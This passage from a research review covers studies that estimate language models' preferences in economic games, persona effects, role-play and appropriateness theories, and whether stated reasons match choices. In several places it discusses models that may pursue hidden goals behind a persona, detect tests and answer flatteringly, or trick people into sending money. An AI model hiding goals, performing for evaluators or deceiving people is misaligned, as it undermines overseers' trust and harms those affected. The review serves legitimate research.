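*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − *q* × payoff gap + *e* × environmental outcome.

Here *m* is the weight on money, *a* is the share of that weight that goes to the partner, and *e* is the weight on the environment. The weight *q* is positive for a player who dislikes inequality and negative for one who likes it. The absolute values of *m*, *q* and *e* add up to 1. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this one treats being ahead and being behind as equally bad.

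A second part of the model describes how a player with these preferences might fall short of the best choice. It has five parameters: how reliably the player picks actions with higher values, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its last move, and how often it picks at random. The probability of an action is

(1 − *ε*)[(1 − *ω*) × *P*<sub>full</sub> + *ω* × *P*<sub>one</sub>] + *ε*/11,

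where *P*<sub>full</sub> comes from planning ahead, *P*<sub>one</sub> from considering only the current round, *ω* is the chance of short-sighted planning and *ε* is the chance of a random lapse. Suppose a player who plans ahead would contribute 5 tokens with a probability of 80%, and a short-sighted one with a probability of 10%. If *ω* is 0.25 and *ε* is 0.11, the predicted probability is 0.89 × (0.60 + 0.025) + 0.01, or about 57%.

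The researchers estimated the preferences and the five other parameters together, from 500 scenarios per game. They varied the payoffs so that different motives would favour different choices. In the collective-risk game, suppose a player has 10 tokens and the partner's contribution leaves the pair 5 short of the threshold. If missing the threshold means a 90% chance of losing everything, even a selfish player should contribute 5, because this leaves 5 tokens for certain, while contributing nothing leaves 1 on average. If it means a 10% chance of losing a quarter of the remaining tokens, contributing nothing leaves 9.75 on average, so a player who still contributes 5 probably cares about the partner or the environment.

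This doesn't fully solve the problem. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and errors can explain the same choices, and that their approach would need a model of expectations if the partner's rule were unknown. But their approach is better than attributing every choice that doesn't maximise a payoff to kindness.

### From tests to games, and from one game to another

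Each model also took 15 elicitation tests, short choice tasks that isolate one or two preferences. Ten came from earlier research, and the researchers designed the other five. In some tests, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it could give up tokens to support an environmental organisation or to retire carbon emission permits.

Without a persona, the models gave more weight to others' payoffs and the environment in the tests than in the games. In the tests, all three gave their own payoff and the recipient's about equal weight, and they gave the environment a high weight. In every game, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The environmental weight was also lower, and in the common-pool game it was close to zero for all three models.

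Abels and colleagues then used the test results to predict choices in the final round. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. Poor planning can't explain this, because there were no later rounds to plan for. The environmental difference may have arisen partly because a donation to an organisation isn't the same as an abstract unit of environmental benefit. The partner's payoff was in tokens in both settings, so the difference there may instead reflect how a model treats a passive recipient compared with an active partner, or how easily it recognises a plain division of tokens as a test of generosity.

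The researchers also gave the models 24 personas, each with a different combination of the four preferences. One cared only about its own payoff, for example, and another wanted the largest possible gap between the players. The personas described these priorities in words, without numbers. For the 23 personas that had any priorities, the correlation between the estimated and intended weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. Across the games, it was 0.92 for Gemma, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.85 for Muse.

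These correlations are high partly because many of the intended weights were extreme. The next table shows the average estimates for some of them.

| Intended weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of money weight: 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share of money weight: 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money: 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money: 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money: 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
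| Inequality: −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality: −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Environment: 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The models could clearly distinguish a selfish persona from an altruistic one, but they were much worse at expressing a balance. In the games, personas that should have given money a weight of one third gave it almost the same average weight as those that should have given it one half.

The clearest mismatch involved the persona that cared only about the environment. Its estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have given weight to the payoffs even though the prompt said that neither player's payoff mattered for its own sake, or they may have misjudged how the resource would recover. This method could wrongly record such a misjudgment as a weaker preference for the environment.

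The mismatches were at least systematic. The researchers predicted new scenarios better when they estimated both the preferences and the five decision parameters than when they fixed the preferences at their intended values and estimated only the decision parameters. Estimating the preferences but assuming near-perfect decisions also gave worse predictions than estimating both.

They then used all their estimates from one game to predict choices in another, without further fitting. The benchmark was the choice that best served the persona's intended preferences. In most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk game, the transferred estimates predicted the model's actual choice at least as often as the benchmark did. The estimates did slightly worse than the benchmark when predicting Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and when predicting Muse's public goods choices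 from its common-pool choices. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best, possibly because that game combines a personal cost with a shared danger and so resembles both of the others.

This is the best evidence so far that something stable carries over between games, but it may not be the model's own preference. Both games used the same persona prompt, which could have produced similar choices in each. The researchers also transferred the decision parameters, not just the preferences, so a tendency to repeat moves may have helped the predictions as well as what the persona valued. The results without personas rule out the persona prompt as an explanation. In those results, the low weight on the partner's payoff was the same in all three games, but the environmental weight was not.

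A utility function that fits a model's choices within one prompt can predict what the model will choose when the numbers change. If the function also fits when the wording changes, researchers have more reason to attribute it to the model than to the prompt. If it carries over to a different game, it describes more than the model's approach to one kind of problem. A function can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Buchanan and Foster varied the wording but used only one kind of decision. Abels and colleagues used three games but only one description of each game and persona. A stricter test would be to estimate a model's preferences in one game without a persona, then predict its choices in another game with different wording.

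## What can these choices show about motivation?

A utility function that passed such a test would predict a model's choices well, but it wouldn't explain them. Suppose a model prompted as a devoted environmentalist turns down a profitable chance to pollute. It may have worked out what such a person would do, or obeyed the prompt as it would obey a request to answer in French. It may prefer clean rivers even without the persona. Or it may be pursuing something else, such as the user's approval, and staying in the role because that helps. The choice looks the same in every case, so researchers have to change the experiment and see what happens.

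### Four accounts

On the first account, the model enacts a character, outputting what the person described in the persona would probably choose. On the second, it follows "you are selfish" as an instruction, just as it would follow "reply with a whole number". On the third, training has given the model default preferences, which a persona can override as an employer's orders can override an employee's tastes. On the fourth, the model seeks some outcome and treats the role as a means to it.

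The fourth account makes no predictions until the outcome is specified. The table uses the model's own payoff as the outcome, on the assumption that the model treats a stated payoff as worth having.

| Change | Enacts a character | Follows instructions | Has default preferences | Seeks its own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona removed** | Plays whatever character the rest of the prompt suggests | Follows the remaining instructions | Returns to the same default each time | Keeps choosing what pays most |
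| **Same content, new wording** | May change, if the words suggest someone else | No change | No change | No change |
| **Payoffs rescaled so that another action pays most** | Changes if the character cares about money | Changes if the prompt says to earn more | Changes as far as the default weights imply | Changes |
| **Different game** | Acts as such a person would in the new game | Applies the same instructions | The same weights explain both games | Picks the best-paying action in both |
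| **Real consequences** | Changes if the character would take them more seriously | No change unless the prompt asks for one | May change if the defaults concern real people | Drops the role wherever it costs too much |

Researchers would learn little from multiplying every payoff by ten, because the action that paid most would still pay most and none of the accounts clearly predicts a different choice. Changing which action pays most is more useful. In the four-player public goods game, multiplying the pot by 4.8 instead of 1.6 would return 1.2 units to the giver for each unit contributed, making contribution the selfish choice. A model should then switch from giving nothing to giving everything, whether it is seeking its own payoff, playing a selfish character, or following an instruction to earn as much as possible.

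The first two accounts also predict the same gift whenever the persona names a preference, because playing a generous character and following an instruction to be generous both mean giving generously. A persona that names an occupation distinguishes them better. "You are an electrician" doesn't tell the model how much to give, so if it gives different amounts as an electrician and as a nurse, it is probably drawing on some idea of what those people are like.

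If the model cares only about real payoffs, the fourth account becomes hard to distinguish from the second. Such a model loses nothing by playing along with a hypothetical game, so it may as well do what the user seems to want. Telling the two accounts apart would then require choices with real consequences.

Wording effects are hard to explain on any account but the first. Llama's estimated risk aversion changed sixtyfold between two descriptions of the same portfolios, which is inconsistent with a stable default or a competent pursuit of returns. Even the first account doesn't explain this change easily, since it is hard to see what new character a compact list of numbers would suggest. A tendency to pick whichever option comes first doesn't fit any of the four accounts.

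### A model told to care only about its own payoff

A language model playing the dictator keeps all 100 dollars when given the prompt "You only care about your own payoff." The model could be playing a selfish character, following the instruction, or choosing the highest payoff. It could also be selfish by default, in which case it would have kept the money without the prompt.

Changing the game does little to distinguish a model that wants the money from one that is playing a selfish role. Suppose the dictator got back $1.20 for every dollar given away. A model that wanted the money would give away all $100 and finish with $120, but so would a model playing the selfish role competently. Because the persona defines the role by the payoff, both models would make the same choice in every game, unless the one playing the role mistook it for a general dislike of giving.

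Researchers learn more by changing the persona, for example by telling the model to care only about the other player's payoff and checking whether it still takes the money. Abels and colleagues estimated that models in their games stopped favouring their own payoff when given personas that were meant to care only about the partner's. Models with a selfish persona gave the partner's payoff almost no weight, but so did models without a persona, so removing the selfish persona would change little. That comparison alone could suggest that the models were motivated by their own payoff all along.

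In the separate elicitation tests, a selfish persona made a large difference because the models weighted both players' payoffs about equally without one. Whether a selfish persona seems to change a model's default behavior depends on the tasks the researcher uses.

### If personas change choices, does the model lack preferences?

There is good evidence that personas change the choices of many models in many games. This alone doesn't show that the models have no preferences of their own. That common inference also assumes that a chooser with its own preferences would choose the same way in every role, which isn't true of people. For example, a lawyer who argues for a client's innocence may privately prefer a conviction.

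It also fails for a model that prefers to comply. Suppose it values each action *a* according to

*U*(*a*) = *v*(*a*) + *c* × *f*(*a*),

where *v* is how much it likes the division of money, *f* is 1 if the action fits an assigned role and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the weight on complying. Let an even split be worth 10, keeping everything 4, and compliance 8. Without a persona, the model splits the money, because 10 is more than 4. With a selfish persona, keeping everything is worth 4 + 8 = 12, and the model keeps it all. Its choice has reversed, but its preferences haven't changed.

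A taste for compliance with no limit could explain any result, so adding it is useful only if it predicts where compliance stops. In this example, if keeping everything were worth only 1, the total would be 9 and the model would split the money despite its persona. Horton and colleagues may have found such a limit when Llama and DeepSeek, told to care only about fairness, refused to leave both players with nothing. The models may instead have interpreted fairness differently.

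So the inference fails, but it is still true that if a persona can override a model's preferences, the model's choices under that persona are poor evidence of those preferences.

### If the model responds to payoffs, does it want them?

The opposite inference is that a model that responds to payoffs must want them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested four small open models in a game with an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each of whom chose between a green action and a polluting or passive one. In 41 scenarios, the payoffs made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the green action. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for nobody to choose it, an outcome called the "tragedy". The researchers tested the models with and without personas, and with either the full payoff table or a story that left the incentives implicit. They ran each combination five times.

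In the 12 tragedy scenarios, models with personas almost never reached the tragedy, even when the prompt included the full table. Removing the personas without printing the table didn't produce it either. When the researchers did both, the two Qwen models reached the tragedy in 65% to 90% of runs. Llama's choices hardly changed in any condition, and Mistral's only became more varied. March and Olsen had suggested that people might follow whichever is clearer, their role or the consequences. Here, the choices of models with personas fit the role even when the prompt gave the consequences in numbers.

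Qwen responded to payoffs once the personas were removed, but this doesn't show that it wanted the payoffs. The prompts without personas included an instruction to act strategically, so Qwen may have been playing the role of a strategist.

In their 2026 paper, Leibo and colleagues describe how this can happen. If a prompt says that the goal is to maximize quarterly profits and asks for the most effective action, a model trained on business writing will continue with a profitable one. The goal is part of the text being completed, and the model need not have that goal itself. They compare this to the Hadza, a people whose hunters make very effective bows. Expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and many explained their choices with remarks like "it is the Hadza way". An observer could model them as solving an engineering problem even though they weren't.

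The green scenarios give another reason for doubt. With personas and no table, Qwen-32B reached an equilibrium in 96.1% of runs. Without personas and with the table, it did so in only 16.6%, although the payoffs in these scenarios favoured going green. One deviation among the four players is enough to miss the equilibrium, so if all four were equally reliable and chose independently, each player's chance of making the equilibrium choice fell from 99% to 64%. A player that wanted the payoffs and expected the others to go green should have gone green too. The model may have predicted that the others would pollute, or misread the table of 64 numbers. It may also have been acting on a common idea that strategic players don't cooperate.

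The inference also assumes that a stated payoff is something a model can want, which nobody has shown.

### Role play all the way down

The first account draws heavily on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. If the text describes a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue, the most plausible continuation is what that assistant would say next. A persona prompt works the same way. If it is removed, the model still plays a character, because other parts of the text suggest one.

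They add that the model doesn't commit to a single character in advance, and they compare this to the game of 20 questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model may not have chosen one and may just make up answers that fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. In their view, each exchange similarly narrows the range of characters the model could be playing. They describe this as "role-play all the way down," because there is no player with an agenda behind the characters.

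They also acknowledge the main objection, that commercial models aren't base models. They write that after further training, the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. The dictator game supports this worry, because GPT-4o gave exactly 50 dollars in every run and so didn't look like a player making up an object as it went along.

A possible reply comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and that later phases select and refine one of them, the assistant. GPT-4o's even splits could then come from a sharply defined character. This explanation is consistent with the role-play view, but it also makes the first account very similar to the third, because a character that appears whenever the prompt names no other, and that always divides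 money equally, is hard to tell apart from a default preference.

*The persona selection model* leaves open whether anything besides the assistant character has goals of its own. At one extreme, an "outer agent" uses the character for its own ends, which is the fourth account. This is popularly pictured as a masked shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction behind a friendly face. At the other extreme, the model is like a neutral operating system on which the character runs. *Clement Dumas's Shortform* mentions a third possibility, that the character itself steers the text towards outcomes it prefers, even outside the assistant's turn. This is only a suggestion, made in a forum comment as one reading of one experiment.

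Another objection is that a role might have desires of its own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters", the view that it can be useful to treat a character as having beliefs and desires that persist through a conversation, and that characters may exist as entities with minds. The rival view, illusionism, is that there are no such entities. If realism is right, then even when a choice belongs to a role, the role itself may have wanted the outcome. But a desire that lasts for one conversation couldn't explain what the same model does under a different persona in the next.

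### How far inside does a role reach?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a persona changes what a model represents as true. They gave 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They measured the effect with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones. The test statements were false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether.

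Llama easily adopted the prompted personas and answered in character every time the researchers asked who it was. But the personas only slightly changed the probe's truth scores for the claims. Claims the character would have believed scored higher than similar false claims the character would have rejected.

The researchers then trained the models to be the characters, using two methods. They scored the results on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training Llama on 300 answers in character raised the scores by 0.05, and a more intensive method, which also trained the model on its own descriptions of itself as the character, raised them by 0.12. The two versions of Llama differed more in their behaviour. When the researchers presented a claim as the model's own and then asked "Are you sure?", the version trained only on answers stood by the claim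 14% of the time, and the more intensively trained version did so 62% of the time.

This favours the role-play view for prompted personas, the kind most game experiments use. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study is about facts, not what a model values. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probe may track something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A persona also doesn't have to change a model's beliefs to affect its choices. Zhang and colleagues found that copying features from a "selfish" run into a "generous" one made Llama give less.

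### Appropriateness as a theory of choice

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to people and treat each decision as the completion of a pattern. In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana. The theory gives both predictions without assigning a number to either fruit.

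Preferences result from this process rather than driving it. Someone who remembers many happy hours listening to folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it, so they choose it again. Economists usually reason in the other direction, from a fixed taste to a choice. Applied to language models, the theory treats a persona and a payoff table as two parts of the same context.

One objection is that the theory can explain anything. Leibo and colleagues more or less agree. They show that a powerful enough network, given a text that states the goal of maximizing some quantity, will output the action that maximizes it, so pattern completion can imitate any theory based on rewards. They think both kinds of theory can fit all the facts, and they defend theirs as simpler because it doesn't need a reward function. Economists add extra processes to explain why tastes change, and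 Leibo and colleagues compare these to epicycles, the circles that ancient astronomers added to their model of the planets to make it fit what they observed.

It is debatable whether their theory is simpler. It has no reward function, but it relies on a network with billions of learned weights, and nobody can predict what the network will do from those weights without running it. The theory could explain why Qwen followed its persona in Manoranjan and Gaikwad's games, but it could have explained the opposite result equally well.

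The theory still relies partly on preferences. Leibo and colleagues assume that the network chooses as if it had fairly sensible and stable preferences, apart from human-like biases such as sensitivity to framing. Buchanan and Foster found a strong preference for one letter over another when the portfolios were identical, which casts some doubt on this assumption.

Another objection applies only to machines. In 2024, Leibo and colleagues wrote that the most powerful AI systems had come from imitating human language and not from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, especially for models that reason before answering. This doesn't show that a model wants rewards, but a theory that leaves rewards out may not fully explain why reasoning models contribute so little to a common pot.

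### The case for ascribing goals

People can't see one another's motives either. They ascribe goals to others because doing so predicts what others will do, and it would be odd to require more than that before ascribing goals to a model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out a similar standard, under which whether a language model has beliefs and desires depends partly on whether it has robust dispositions to act. A pattern of generosity that held across many situations might meet that standard, though a single generous gift wouldn't.

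There is some evidence of such patterns. In Abels and colleagues' games, estimates of what a model values in one game helped predict its choices in the others. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different companies and generations across a wider set of games. It criticizes earlier studies for using only three to seven models, usually from one or two companies, and only a few games, mostly variants of the prisoner's dilemma. Such studies can't show whether a model's behavior in one game reflects a general disposition. The paper examines whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also trusts in the trust game and makes fair offers in the ultimatum game. The models converged in competitive settings but diverged in cooperative ones.

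The third account would predict differences between companies, because each company trains its models differently. The first account would also predict them if each company had refined a different assistant character.

It is reasonable to say that a model with a certain prompt pursues its own payoff if this predicts its choices in new games. The description may be accurate and useful whatever is happening inside the model. But the model may not pursue the same goal with another prompt. Without personas, Abels and colleagues' models put themselves first only in the games, so any goal they had was narrower than wanting money.

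### Do models recognize the test?

A model that can detect it is in an experiment may give the answer that makes it look good. Games are often easy to detect. Li and Shirado opened their prompts with "You are participating in a game," and some models can state the rules of famous games.

A model can recognize an economic game without treating it as a test of its own character, and there seems to be little direct evidence that models treat games this way. DeepSeek-R1 made tiny offers in the ultimatum game even though it could recall what people usually offer, so recognition doesn't always lead to a flattering answer. The closest comparison may be Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, in which o1-mini mostly kept free-riding when they retold the game as a story. But a story about a shared pot may be just as easy to recognize.

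A better experiment would hide the same kind of decision in ordinary work. A model could first divide 100 dollars in a standard dictator game. Then, as one small step in a long assignment, it could divide 100 hours of computing time between its own task and another agent's. If it shared equally only in the game, a plausible reason would be that it recognized the game as a test, although it may also treat money and computing time differently.

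### Do stated reasons match choices?

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) checked whether negative judgements of a person affect how much money others give them. Players had 30 cents and could share any amount with "Person X". Person X was either "Bayesian", meaning they relied on statistics when judging others, or "egalitarian". The median person gave the Bayesian nothing and the egalitarian 15 cents.

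Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same medians, but it gave exactly those amounts every time. On a scale from 0 (the two sets of gifts overlap completely) to 1 (they don't overlap at all), the difference was 0.42 for people and 1 for Claude. GPT-4o's median was 15 cents for both, and its difference was only 0.06. Criticism from GPT-4o would therefore be a very weak predictor of how much it will share. Claude did give the two people different amounts, but so rigidly that it looks more like following a rule than feeling disapproval.

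The explanations that models give for their choices can also be misleading. When Sun and Zhang steered Qwen towards forgiveness at extreme strengths, its stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice. This was one small model with altered activations, and an unaltered model may be more consistent. Researchers could test this by asking a model for its reason, changing the prompt so that the reason no longer applies, and checking whether the choice changes. A model that explains a 40-dollar offer as a way to avoid rejection should offer less when the responder can't reject it.

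### Would real consequences change the choice?

The payoffs in the experiments described so far were stated but not paid, so these experiments can't fill in the last row of the table. Paying the model wouldn't be enough, because it calculates the same probabilities for its answer from identical prompts whether or not someone transfers money afterwards. Real consequences can affect a choice only through information that reaches the model, such as a bank balance it can check or a reply from the person who received the money.

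An experimenter could give a model control of a small real budget, show it the remaining balance after each gift, and compare its choices with those in a hypothetical version. But the real balance would also reach the model as text. A model playing a character might respond to it as that character would, or a model might treat it as part of the test. Researchers would also need to put something at stake that the model had some reason to care about, and it is doubtful that money qualifies.

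A model's choices can affect other people whether or not the model cares about the consequences. Shanahan and colleagues point out that when an agent can send email or use a bank account, the difference between playing a self-interested character and being self-interested starts to look "a little moot". Someone the agent tricks into sending real money loses it either way. A company deciding whether to let a model negotiate for it can therefore learn a lot from how the model chooses under the prompts the company will use, even if nobody can say what the model wants.
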